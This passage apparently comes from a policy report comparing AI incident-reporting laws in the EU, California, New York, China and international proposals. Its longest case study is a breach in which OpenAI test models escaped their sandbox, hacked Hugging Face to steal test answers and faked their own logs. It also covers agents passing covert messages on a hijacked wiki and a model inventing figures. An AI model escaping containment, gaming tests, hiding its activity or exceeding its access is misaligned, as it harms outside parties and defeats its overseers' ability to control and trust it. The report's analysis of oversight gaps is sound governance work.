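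Short deadlines make sense for dangers that are still spreading, provided the first report can be a few lines long. There is less reason to hurry when the harm is over and the cause takes weeks to establish, as with a hiring tool that turned down women for a year before the employer withdrew it. The EU's deadlines only partly reflect this difference. A provider has two days to report a widespread infringement, even if it has already switched the system off. But a provider that did not at first suspect its system's fault had caused a death could take ten days to report it, even if the fault might soon kill again. California's 24-hour rule fits the urgency better because it depends on whether the danger is imminent. However, it covers only critical safety incidents, so the faulty ambulance system would not trigger it.

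### Reports that companies later withdraw

Deadlines also change how many incidents an authority records, even if the same things go wrong. Suppose companies in a country suspect an AI system in 100 deaths a year, and investigations eventually clear the system in 40 of them. If companies must report within 72 hours of suspecting the system, the authority may receive all 100 reports. If they have fifteen days, they might clear the system in 30 cases before the deadline and report only 70. If the clock starts only when an investigation confirms the system's role, the authority receives 60.

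The totals converge only if companies withdraw their false alarms and the authority removes them from its figures. Article 73 has no procedure for withdrawing a report, although the complete report should show that the system was not to blame. The Code's final report and China's 30-day review should do the same. In California, where corrections are optional, a mistaken report could remain in the files unless Cal OES spots the mistake during its review.

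A total also depends on when someone compiles it. Many of December's reports will still be provisional in January, so an annual figure published then may fall by the summer as investigations finish. This would inflate the latest year's count relative to earlier years, which could look like a sudden rise in incidents. An authority can avoid the problem by publishing separate counts of first reports and confirmed incidents, with the date of the count.

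A longer limit produces fewer false alarms, but the count may not be more accurate. The company investigates its own system, and if it finds no incident within the limit, the authority never sees the evidence. Some of the 30 cases that companies dropped before day 15 may have been real incidents that they wrongly dismissed. An authority that receives reports of suspected incidents can at least check why a company withdrew one.

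Comparing New York and California may soon show how large these effects are, because both states define a critical safety incident the same way. A developer that has strong evidence of an incident but finds on day 10 that none occurred will already have reported the suspected incident in New York, but may never have to report it in California.

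## One event under several definitions: the Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reported. The company had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. The models left the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. They reached a limited amount of private data. Nobody was injured, and the financial harm was small.

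The breach was almost certainly an AI incident under the OECD's definition, because a company that had no part in the test suffered actual harm. Whether it had to be reported depends on which law applies, and lawyers still disagree about the answer under EU law.

### Why California required no report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the fullest legal analysis, had reached a more cautious version of the same conclusion in July.

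Arnold and Llerena first set aside three of the definition's four parts, which all require actual harm of a kind that did not occur here. One of these, "loss of control", applies only if someone dies or is injured, although the phrase itself sounds like a fair description of the breach. The remaining part, on deception, has three conditions, and Arnold and Llerena find room for doubt in each.

The first condition requires the models to have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. They got around their restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers. This could be read as deception, or as simply using every available means to finish the task, and in July the public did not know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. Better evidence came in late August, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an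 independent investigation. Mission Local reports that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. A developer could dispute why they did so, but faking logs is much easier to call deceptive than taking a clever shortcut.

The deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills on a set task in a closed environment, not to elicit deception, let alone an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the statute better. If the exclusion covered every safety evaluation, a developer would never have to report deception it discovered during testing, which is when it is most likely to discover it.

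The case for reporting is weakest on the last condition, that the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena accept that a model able to hack on its own can do more damage, but point out that most capability improvements have this effect. A breach with no injuries and little financial loss falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The counterargument is that an unsupervised cyberattack is one of the three kinds of conduct in California's definition of catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's models had carried one out against a company that nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident". But without a baseline for the increase in risk, a developer that already knew how well its models could hack might reply that the breach had exposed a weak test environment and had not made a catastrophe more likely.

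All three conditions must hold, so OpenAI needed a good objection to only one of them. Snow spoke before METR and Redwood Research published their findings, but the faked logs would have been relevant only to the first condition.

Cal OES would not have learned much from a report anyway. California's fifteen-day deadline, counted from OpenAI's announcement, would have fallen on 5 August. Küsters recounts in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that two OpenAI employees spent forty minutes that day describing the breach at a security conference in Las Vegas. The short statement SB 53 requires could have been far less detailed than their talk. Arnold and Llerena list what such a report could leave out, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether earlier incidents should have warned it.

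The state can investigate the breach in other ways, and Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, went beyond criticising the threshold and said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all.

New York and Illinois had no reporting duty in force in July, since their laws take effect on 1 January 2027. A similar breach after that date would be judged under the same definition, probably with the same result. If it qualified, the developer would have 72 hours to report it, which in OpenAI's case would have ended on 24 July at the latest. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that no AI breakout had clearly met the states' definition by the end of November, although Anthropic, Google and Meta had disclosed breakouts of their own.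 Representative Moran's federal bill would probably have required a report on the Hugging Face breach within seven days, because it covers attempts to gain unauthorised access even when nobody is hurt.

### Whether the AI Act covers unreleased models

OpenAI informed the AI Office about the breach, but that does not settle whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the breach was reportable under the AI Act, but warn that future incidents may not be. Küsters, who works for the think tank cep, concludes that the breach probably fell outside the Act's reporting rules. The disagreement involves two questions, one about the harm and one about the model.

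The harm caused by the breach gives little support for a duty to report under the Act's definition. Fischer and Presta note that the breach caused no death or injury, did not disrupt critical infrastructure, and arguably did not infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The exposed data could support an argument about privacy rights, but the amount was limited, and the European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems focuses on large-scale infringements.

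The Code of Practice makes the case much stronger, because it adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list and OpenAI has signed it. Even so, the category may not cover this breach. The Code's example of stolen model weights suggests that its drafters were thinking of attacks on a developer, whereas in July the developer's own models carried out the attack. But the Code also mentions cyberattacks in general, and the models had to get past OpenAI's own security before they could reach anyone else's systems. If the category applies, the five-day limit expired on 26 July at the latest.

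The question about the model is harder. Küsters argues that the developer of an unreleased research model has no clear duty to report to the AI Office. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, and the reporting duty in Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of models already on the market. OpenAI was running an internal test, and it has said that the model chiefly responsible was a research model it never released.

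The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run. The duty to report incidents is in the same article, so it would be odd for it to begin much later. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a product is placed on the market or put into service.

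The Commission has an easier case when a company later releases the model, because it can argue that the duties reach back from the release to the training. That argument doesn't cover a research model that is never released, however much damage it does. Article 2(8) does keep testing in real-world conditions within the Act, but this helps little, because OpenAI never meant the test to leave its own network.

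The exemption may be easier to rule out for GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounts of the breach distinguish from the unreleased model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market in July, its provider was subject to Article 55, and testing it again was no longer testing before release. OpenAI might answer that the unreleased model caused most of the damage, but the Act requires only that an AI system led to the harm directly or indirectly, not that it contributed more than another model.

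The better reading seems to be that a company that has signed the Code has a duty to report. For a company that has not signed, and whose unreleased model acts alone, I think Küsters is probably right. That gap would be unfortunate. Arnold and Llerena expect developers' strongest models to be the ones they use internally, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions. Küsters points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified ones. He wants the Commission to explain, in the Code or in guidance, how companies should report serious incidents that happen before release.

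The courts may get to the question first. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. She cites lawyers who argue that the research exemption puts testing outside the Act. A company that volunteers information has not conceded that the law required it, so OpenAI can cooperate with the AI Office and still dispute the duty later.

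### The German wiki and the RubyGems incident

A second OpenAI episode led to an EU incident report, though it did even less harm. For two months, OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. Nothing was stolen, and nobody has shown any measurable harm. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, calling it misalignment, meaning the agents had behaved in ways it did not intend. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier then confirmed that OpenAI had submitted an incident report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

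Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has explained which obligation the report was meant to fulfil. The agents took over a website without permission, so OpenAI may have treated the episode as a cybersecurity breach under the Code. Or it may have thought that no duty applied and reported anyway, given the prospect of an investigation and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is also unknown whether the agents ran on a released model. If they did not, Küsters' argument would apply to the wiki as well.

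Regnier would not say when the report arrived. The episode took place in the spring, but the Code's five days start when the provider becomes aware of a breach. Reuters established that OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki weeks before the company publicly confirmed it. If the five-day limit applied, a report filed only after the confirmation was late, but one filed when the leaders first heard may have been on time. Without the filing date, outsiders cannot tell whether the first reporting deadline for general-purpose models is working.

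Regnier said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies have to be precise about the measures they intend to take. The Commission therefore seems to read the reports closely, even where it is uncertain whether companies have to send them.

In a third episode, in May, OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no incident report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Soares says the AI Act required a report, but Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require one.

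The AI Office thus has a report on a wiki where no one has shown any damage, and no report on RubyGems. There may be a good legal reason for the difference, but nobody has given one publicly. For now, an EU count of model developers' reports would partly measure what each company chose to send.

### If the victim had been a Chinese company

China's rules did not apply to the breach, but suppose the same models had broken into a Chinese platform for sharing AI models and done the same amount of damage.

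Under China's rules, the victim would have to report, because the platform is a network operator and the incident harmed its network. In California and the EU, the developer reports. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test. A Chinese platform would have had four hours from noticing the attack to report it, so any report would have reached the authorities long before anyone knew whose model was responsible. The report could still have mentioned an AI agent as the probable cause, since Hugging Face worked that out early on.

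The platform would probably not have had to report, however. A limited amount of private data is unlikely to include the personal information of a million people, and the breach is not known to have cut off a service that 100,000 people depend on. The threshold it was most likely to reach is a direct economic loss of RMB 5 million. A large company could spend that much on investigating an attack and rebuilding its systems, though probably not all of this would count as direct loss. The theft of important data could also make the breach reportable.

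CAC might ask for a report anyway under its catch-all for comparable threats, since an American company's models breaking into a Chinese platform would be politically sensitive. A Chinese developer of the models would also be a network operator, but an escape within its own network would have little public impact and probably would not count as a separate incident.

### The criticism of California's threshold

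Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the state laws require reports when the government hardly needs them. If a model kills people or does a billion dollars' worth of damage, officials will hear about it without a report from the developer. Without reports, they would miss the events that precede such harm, but most of these fall below the reporting threshold.

Arnold and Llerena also criticise SB 53 for requiring a developer to establish the facts before the duty to report arises. A developer often cannot tell whether a model deceived it, or whether the risk of a catastrophe has risen, until someone has investigated, and reporting is supposed to start that investigation. They would keep deception and loss of control as sufficient grounds for a report but would not require either one. They would also require reports of unexpected behaviour, of advanced capabilities in fields such as cyberattacks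 and biology, and of failures in safety or security. They argue that reporting this wide range of events would not be a heavy burden because the states ask for so little information.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, makes a similar criticism of both California and the EU. It recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use, with independent investigations of the serious ones. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI let outside investigators examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem.

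In response to the criticism, a Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The statement describes the law correctly and reflects a reasonable worry, since an emergency office would learn very little about catastrophes from notices about every stolen password at every AI company.

But the critics want reports only of attacks that a company's own models carry out. These are a small part of the cybersecurity incidents at AI companies and much closer to the purpose of SB 53. The number of reports would become a real problem only if the states also required companies to report every failed attempt. Arnold and Llerena would reduce the burden by allowing longer deadlines for events like the Hugging Face breach, or a simple notice first and a full report once the company has dealt with the damage.

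Governor Newsom's office said instead that the state designed SB 53 to be updated as threats evolve. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED in July that he still thought it was strong but didn't consider the work finished. By September he was saying that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach.

### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had supported only after Newsom signed it. OpenAI wants the law to cover models that are still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past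 another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

The Hugging Face breach would easily fit this description. The German wiki case might not, because the agents do not seem to have obtained anything confidential there. The word "could" would also include failed attempts, which SB 53 mostly does not cover.

OpenAI's request, though, concerns monitoring and security more than reporting. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes it as going beyond reporting to require monitoring throughout development. If California adopted the monitoring duty but kept its definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect another breach of this kind without having to tell Cal OES, and the state's annual count would remain at zero.

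Better monitoring would still help, because developers cannot report what they have not noticed. OpenAI's monitoring did not catch its agents' earlier coordination inside the company's systems. According to Küsters, OpenAI learned of it about two months later, through an unrelated outage. Outsiders found the agents on the German wiki.

Some people suspect OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that costly new requirements could protect established companies from smaller competitors, though he added that the protections may be necessary. OpenAI had made a similar point about compliance costs a year earlier, while arguing for fewer state rules. SB 53 limits this effect for now because its threshold of 10^26 training operations leaves out most small developers.

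OpenAI made the request in the last days of California's legislative session, and it was unclear whether there was time to amend the law. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta still described the state's definition as narrow.

### The disclosure rules OpenAI wrote for itself

When OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode in early September, it wrote that standards for sharing misalignment incidents were overdue and promised a framework within weeks, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. OpenAI published the framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September. It is voluntary, and the reports go to the public instead of an authority.

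Any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, give the time limits as six business days for a case that is ready for disclosure and twelve for one that needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, take longer, so another breach like the one at Hugging Face would probably go on the slowest track. OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, but security and legal obligations can delay the details. An employee whose superiors decide against disclosure can take the matter to senior leadership.

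OpenAI's framework is much wider than any of the laws in one respect. OpenAI says it favours disclosure even when an incident's significance is uncertain, so disclosure does not require evidence of harm. It published six incidents with the framework. In one, a model searched for exposed access keys and then invented earnings figures it could not find. In another, models uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. None of the six would clearly have to be reported in California.

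OpenAI wrote that it had observed the six over the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October. This suggests that at least one went unnoticed for more than four months.

Voluntary disclosure was slow in two other cases. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

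### How often each system would count the breach

Most people would call the attack on Hugging Face a single incident. About 700 agents took part, but they came from one developer, attacked one company and were all trying to pass the same test. It is less clear how to count the intrusions by Anthropic and Google models, which each entered the systems of three organisations. A victim-based system like China's could record three incidents where a developer would file one report.

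In November, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU had been affected, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). This suggests that the reports the Commission had received did not add up to a reliable total.

The OECD's news-based monitor, by contrast, probably has several entries for this one breach, because it has a four-day limit for grouping coverage. News about the breach followed five events, each more than four days after the one before: Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July, OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, the conference talk on 5 August, the independent investigation in late August and the EU's inquiry in October.

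The table compares the likely counts. The Chinese row assumes that the victims were Chinese network operators.

| System | Hugging Face breach | German wiki |
|---|---|---|
| California | 0 | 0 |
| New York and Illinois | 0, and probably 0 for a similar event after 1 January 2027 | 0, and probably 0 for a similar event after 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Office | 1 notification, though the duty to report is in dispute | 1 report, on an unknown legal basis |
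| China (hypothetical) | Probably 0, or 1 if the losses or the data reached a threshold | Probably 0 |
| OECD monitor | Probably several | Probably at least 1 |

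## Proposals for countries to notify each other and to share a reporting format

OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare portal. No treaty required the United States to warn Australia sooner, and California's law probably did not require OpenAI to tell American officials either. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general gap. Binding cross-border rules, such as the EU's on cybersecurity, cover AI incidents only incidentally, while countries' commitments at AI summits are voluntary and set no thresholds.

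Under some proposals to close the gap, governments would warn each other of grave incidents. Under others, each country would collect its own reports on a common form, so that an official in Warsaw could understand a report filed in Sacramento. A country could adopt either measure without the other.

### Nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks

Proposals for warnings between governments mostly borrow from two existing agreements. States adopted the first, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, which other countries had discovered when a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Article 1 applies when radioactive material escapes, or is likely to, and may cross a border and affect safety in another country. The state must then notify the countries at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) "forthwith",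 giving the nature, time and exact location of the accident. It later provides details such as the presumed cause, the weather and the likely spread.

The Convention has no severity threshold, so a country may have to notify others of a smaller accident near a border but does not have to notify them of a serious one whose effects stay inside the country. The IAEA introduced its seven-level severity scale four years later. Gomez and colleagues point out that the scale exists to inform the public and does not determine whether a state must notify others.

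Under the International Health Regulations, in force since 2007, a country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of an outbreak within 24 hours of assessing that it meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread internationally, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. The country does not have to confirm the cause first. Four diseases, including smallpox and SARS, are always notifiable. Countries should also assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so WHO should be notified within about three days of a report reaching the national authorities.

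States have not always met these duties. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope, in the air, but no country reported an accident. Scientists later traced the release to the southern Urals, where Russia has a plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied that the plant was the source. The amounts that reached the rest of Europe were too small to endanger anyone, so Russia could also have argued that the Convention did not apply.

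WHO learned of the first COVID-19 cases on 31 December 2019 from a notice on a Wuhan health authority's website. It asked China for information the next day and received details of 44 cases on 3 January. South Africa was much more forthcoming about the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. A government that expects other countries to restrict its AI industry after it reports an incident has a reason to delay notifying them.

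### Eight criteria for an international response

Gomez and colleagues have proposed the most detailed criteria for when an AI incident should trigger international action. They reviewed SB 53, the AI Act, the Code of Practice and eight frameworks from other fields, and narrowed 27 candidate criteria down to eight. An assessor applies these using a flowchart with three possible results: "escalate" (an international response is needed), "alert" (information or support is needed) and "discard" (nothing is needed at the international level).

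1. Was AI a causal factor? If this is uncertain, the case stays open while someone gathers evidence.
2. Is the system in scope? On paper, the framework excludes no field.
3. Does the incident require immediate escalation?
4. Is it part of a broader pattern?
5. Has it caused severe or catastrophic harm, the top two levels of a five-level scale? If so, escalate.
6. Does the way the harm is spreading call for international coordination?
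7. Does permanent damage in one country have consequences in others? If so, escalate.
8. Was it a near miss that could have caused severe harm, and could the same flaw affect other developers or countries? If so, send an alert.

The third criterion covers events that have not yet hurt anyone. An incident escalates at once if a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also escalates at once if someone has taken a dangerous model's weights and nobody has confirmed that the leak is contained, or if a developer cannot confirm that it can correct or shut down its system. Gomez and colleagues justify this on the grounds that there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the harm.

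Under this criterion, other governments would hear directly about the stolen weights, if the model was dangerous enough, and about the foiled pathogen plot, two of the cases that California would probably not hear about.

The fourth criterion deals with many small incidents that add up. An assessor looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause and, if one is recent enough, adds the harm together. The time window depends on what the incidents share:

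- 30 days for a technical cause, such as the same model or training data;
- 60 days for a similar context, such as companion chatbots used by the same kind of people;
- 90 days for a behaviour that arises separately in different models, such as flattering users or making things up.

The windows differ because it takes longer to notice a pattern across several companies. The idea of combining related incidents comes from DORA, the EU regulation for financial firms, which does this over six months. A bank can apply that rule to its own records, but an AI developer can reliably match only technical causes. A body with access to several companies' reports would have to find the other patterns, and none exists yet.

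The sixth criterion seems too broad. Read literally, it requires escalation whenever harm is confirmed in two countries, however slight the harm, so a chatbot that overcharged a few customers in France and Belgium would require an international response. If harm has reached only one country but is still spreading across borders, the assessor escalates when the harm is irreversible or when another country must help to contain it, and otherwise sends an alert. This test is more sensible and could also apply to harm in two countries.

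The fifth criterion has the opposite problem to the nuclear convention, because severe harm leads to escalation even if it stays inside one country. Few deaths like the one in the ambulance example would call for an international response. Services abroad that use the same software would need to know about such a death, but an alert would be enough to inform them.

Whether the Hugging Face breach would require escalation could depend on whether the exposed private data belonged to people in two countries. If it did, the sixth criterion would require escalation. Otherwise, the breach would probably lead to an alert as a near miss, because Anthropic and Google models have since escaped from tests too. Immediate escalation would be hard to justify, because OpenAI was presumably able to shut down its models once it noticed that they had caused the breach. The RubyGems incident in May would fall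 within the 90-day window, but adding its harm would change little.

### How the criteria performed on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried the flowchart on ten incidents and on variations of them. Five led to escalation: a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code, sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, and two Russian influence operations. Two led to alerts. In one, security researchers got into an exposed database on a platform for AI agents within three minutes. In the other, an agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

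Gomez and colleagues discarded the remaining three cases. One was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, in which nobody knew whether AI had played a part. Discarding it seems at odds with the first criterion, which keeps uncertain cases open. Another was a school shooting in Canada, where OpenAI had flagged the attacker's violent chats but not alerted the authorities. The AI system could have provided a warning but did not cause the attack. The third was Israel's reported use of AI to select military targets. They discarded it as a military case, although their second criterion excludes no field, and estimated that it would otherwise have been the most severe of the ten.

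The test also showed that the severity scale measures harms such as casualties and financial losses better than distress or humiliation. Because of this, neither the Grok deepfakes nor the psychological harm case reached the "severe" level in any single category, even though Grok's users made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at the peak, some of them of children, and regulators in twelve jurisdictions opened investigations. Both cases escalated only because the harm crossed borders. The paper is inconsistent on this point, because it also says the deepfakes met the severity criterion once the images were counted together.

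Ongoing harm is also difficult to handle because a problem in a global service can meet the cross-border criterion every week. OpenAI, for example, has reported that around 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Such a problem would either be escalated permanently or come to be ignored. Gomez and colleagues suggest treating it as banks treat fraud, by agreeing on a normal level and escalating when losses rise well above it. Chatbot companies would first have to measure the same thing, and each currently uses its own categories.

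A test on ten incidents can reveal faults in the flowchart but is too small to show that it works. The researchers who designed the criteria also applied them, and they acknowledge that other assessors might reach different results. They propose exercises with governments and companies as the next step. They do not specify which institution would make the decision, and the flowchart sets no deadline for sending a warning.

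### The US–China channel and other proposals

The United States and China have come closest to an actual arrangement. At talks in New York in September 2026, the American side proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). On 25 September, after President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries had agreed on a dialogue about AI and a communication channel for incidents. The next round of talks was due by November (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*).

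The national security trigger is flexible because each government decides for itself what counts as a threat. Faulty medical software that killed patients in both countries would probably not count. The channel would be most useful if a model from one country broke into a power company in the other, since the victim's government could easily mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. But the developer's government would also be most reluctant to admit what had happened in such a case. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, list mistrust and American accusations of AI theft among the obstacles, although the experts they cite see room to cooperate on shared cybersecurity weaknesses.

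A forum post, *the first 72 hours after a frontier ai incident*, proposes that governments set up a technical channel in advance to reduce the risk of a mistaken accusation. They would use it as soon as an incident plausibly involves someone abroad, before anyone publicly assigns blame, and could then exchange limited evidence and clarify their intentions. This threshold is low, but asking privately would do little harm.

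Other proposals give the United Nations a central role. Chatham House, a London think tank, suggests that states agree on "red lines" before a crisis, and that crossing one should activate a prepared protocol, such as one for reporting threats when someone uses AI to design a biological weapon. UN offices could keep these protocols ready without waiting for a comprehensive treaty. Experts need to know what has gone wrong before to draw such lines well. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) treats incident data as the evidence for refining and enforcing red lines.

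The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which Chinese and foreign experts wrote together, goes further by proposing both cross-border reporting on high-risk models, with the nuclear convention as a precedent, and a UN-centred platform to coordinate the response to extreme risks. That response could include suspending dangerous experiments or halting a model's deployment. It also suggests that states might gradually accept binding obligations through conventions. Governments may agree more readily to send warnings than to let others stop their companies' experiments, so combining the two could delay both.

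The table compares the more specific arrangements.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Time limit | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear convention | A release that may cross a border and affect safety there | "Forthwith" | Countries at risk and the IAEA |
| Health regulations | Two of four answers are yes, or a listed disease | 24 hours after assessment | WHO |
| Gomez and colleagues | Eight criteria | Not set | Left open |
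| US–China channel | A threat to national security, in the American proposal | None announced in September | The other government |
| *the first 72 hours after a frontier ai incident* | A plausible foreign link | Before public attribution | A foreign counterpart |

### Where the comparison with reactors and viruses fails

Hiding a radioactive cloud or a new disease is risky because neighbouring countries can detect it themselves, but an AI incident may leave no trace outside the developer's servers. Lawfare describes proposals for an international agency to monitor advanced chips as the IAEA monitors uranium, but monitoring chips would mainly show who could train a large model, not whether a model had escaped. Gomez and colleagues note that developers usually see the early signs first and have the least incentive to report them.

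Governments therefore depend on their own reporting laws to learn about incidents. The United States could not have warned Australia about the Medicare breach if no one had told American officials, and a treaty would not have changed this unless it required countries to collect the reports. The health regulations similarly require countries to maintain disease surveillance. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) shows how a country could collect reports about AI. A developer would have to argue before deployment that its system does not endanger national security, and then tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering any event that weakened the argument. The agency would often know early enough to warn other countries.

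It is also harder to attribute an AI incident to one country than a reactor accident, because a company may train a model in one country and run it in a second, while the harm occurs in a third. The victim's government may see the damage but not know the cause, which the developer's government may know without knowing who was hurt. A duty that falls only on the country where the event occurred, as in the health regulations, would cover only one of these governments. It would make more sense to require a warning from any government that learns of the incident and has reason to think others are at risk.

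Gomez and colleagues cite a finding that more than a third of recent incidents in the AI Incident Database have no identifiable developer. Evidence of the Russian influence operations came from intelligence services, journalists and media audits, and even perfect access to developers' logs would not have revealed the pattern.

Trade secrets are a bigger problem for AI warnings than for nuclear ones. A country can report a radioactive cloud without explaining how the reactor works, but a warning that a model escaped its test environment is much less useful if it doesn't explain how the model got out. Those details could help a competitor, or an attacker who wants to repeat the escape, so officials would have to decide quickly how much to share and with whom.

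The nuclear convention lets states decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and the AI Act excludes military systems altogether. A warning system for AI would probably need a similar exception, which would exclude some of the most dangerous incidents. Separate military channels could cover some of these, and Gomez and colleagues raise the idea of referring such cases elsewhere instead of discarding them.

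AI also lacks the long record of past incidents that guides nuclear and health officials. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that countries cannot wait to learn to coordinate until they have such a record or agree on which threats matter most. It suggests that transparency may achieve a good deal without binding commitments. Some of the necessary connections already exist in cybersecurity, where national emergency response teams belong to networks such as FIRST and APCERT. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* checks for membership in such networks and for joint exercises that involve AI.

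### The OECD's common reporting form

A shared reporting format places fewer demands on governments than a duty to warn each other, because it does not specify what they must report or to whom. The OECD published a common reporting framework by Perset, Aranda and Rispal in February 2025. Sidhu and colleagues note that it uses the OECD's definition of an AI incident and that the OECD intends it as a global benchmark.

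The framework has 29 criteria. The first group records the basic facts, such as what happened, when and where, and which organisations and AI systems were involved. Another covers the harm, including its type and severity. The rest largely follow an older OECD scheme for classifying AI systems:

- people and planet, which covers who or what the system affected;
- economic context, such as the industry and whether the system served critical infrastructure;
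- data and input;
- the AI model;
- task and output, including how independently the system acted.

Most of the criteria are optional, which makes the form easier to adopt but less dependable, because optional details can be left out. The AI Incident Database's detailed scheme for classifying harm is also optional, and when researchers examined the database in 2024, only 214 of more than 750 incidents had entries under it.

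None of the reporting laws in the EU, the United States or China requires companies to use the OECD's form. When the European Commission published its draft guidance on Article 73, it mentioned alignment with the OECD's form, but its template for general-purpose models follows the Code of Practice. California asks for only a few facts, and China has its own form.

A shared form can make up for some of the differences between countries' legal definitions if it records the facts each definition depends on. A reader could then tell whether a report filed in one country would have been required in another.

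| Definition | Facts the reader would need |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Deaths and injuries; whether damage to infrastructure is permanent; which rights obligation someone infringed, and how many people this affected |
| California, New York and Illinois | Whether training took more than 10^26 operations; injuries and financial damage from the single incident; whether weights, loss of control or deception were involved; whether it happened in a test designed to elicit deception |
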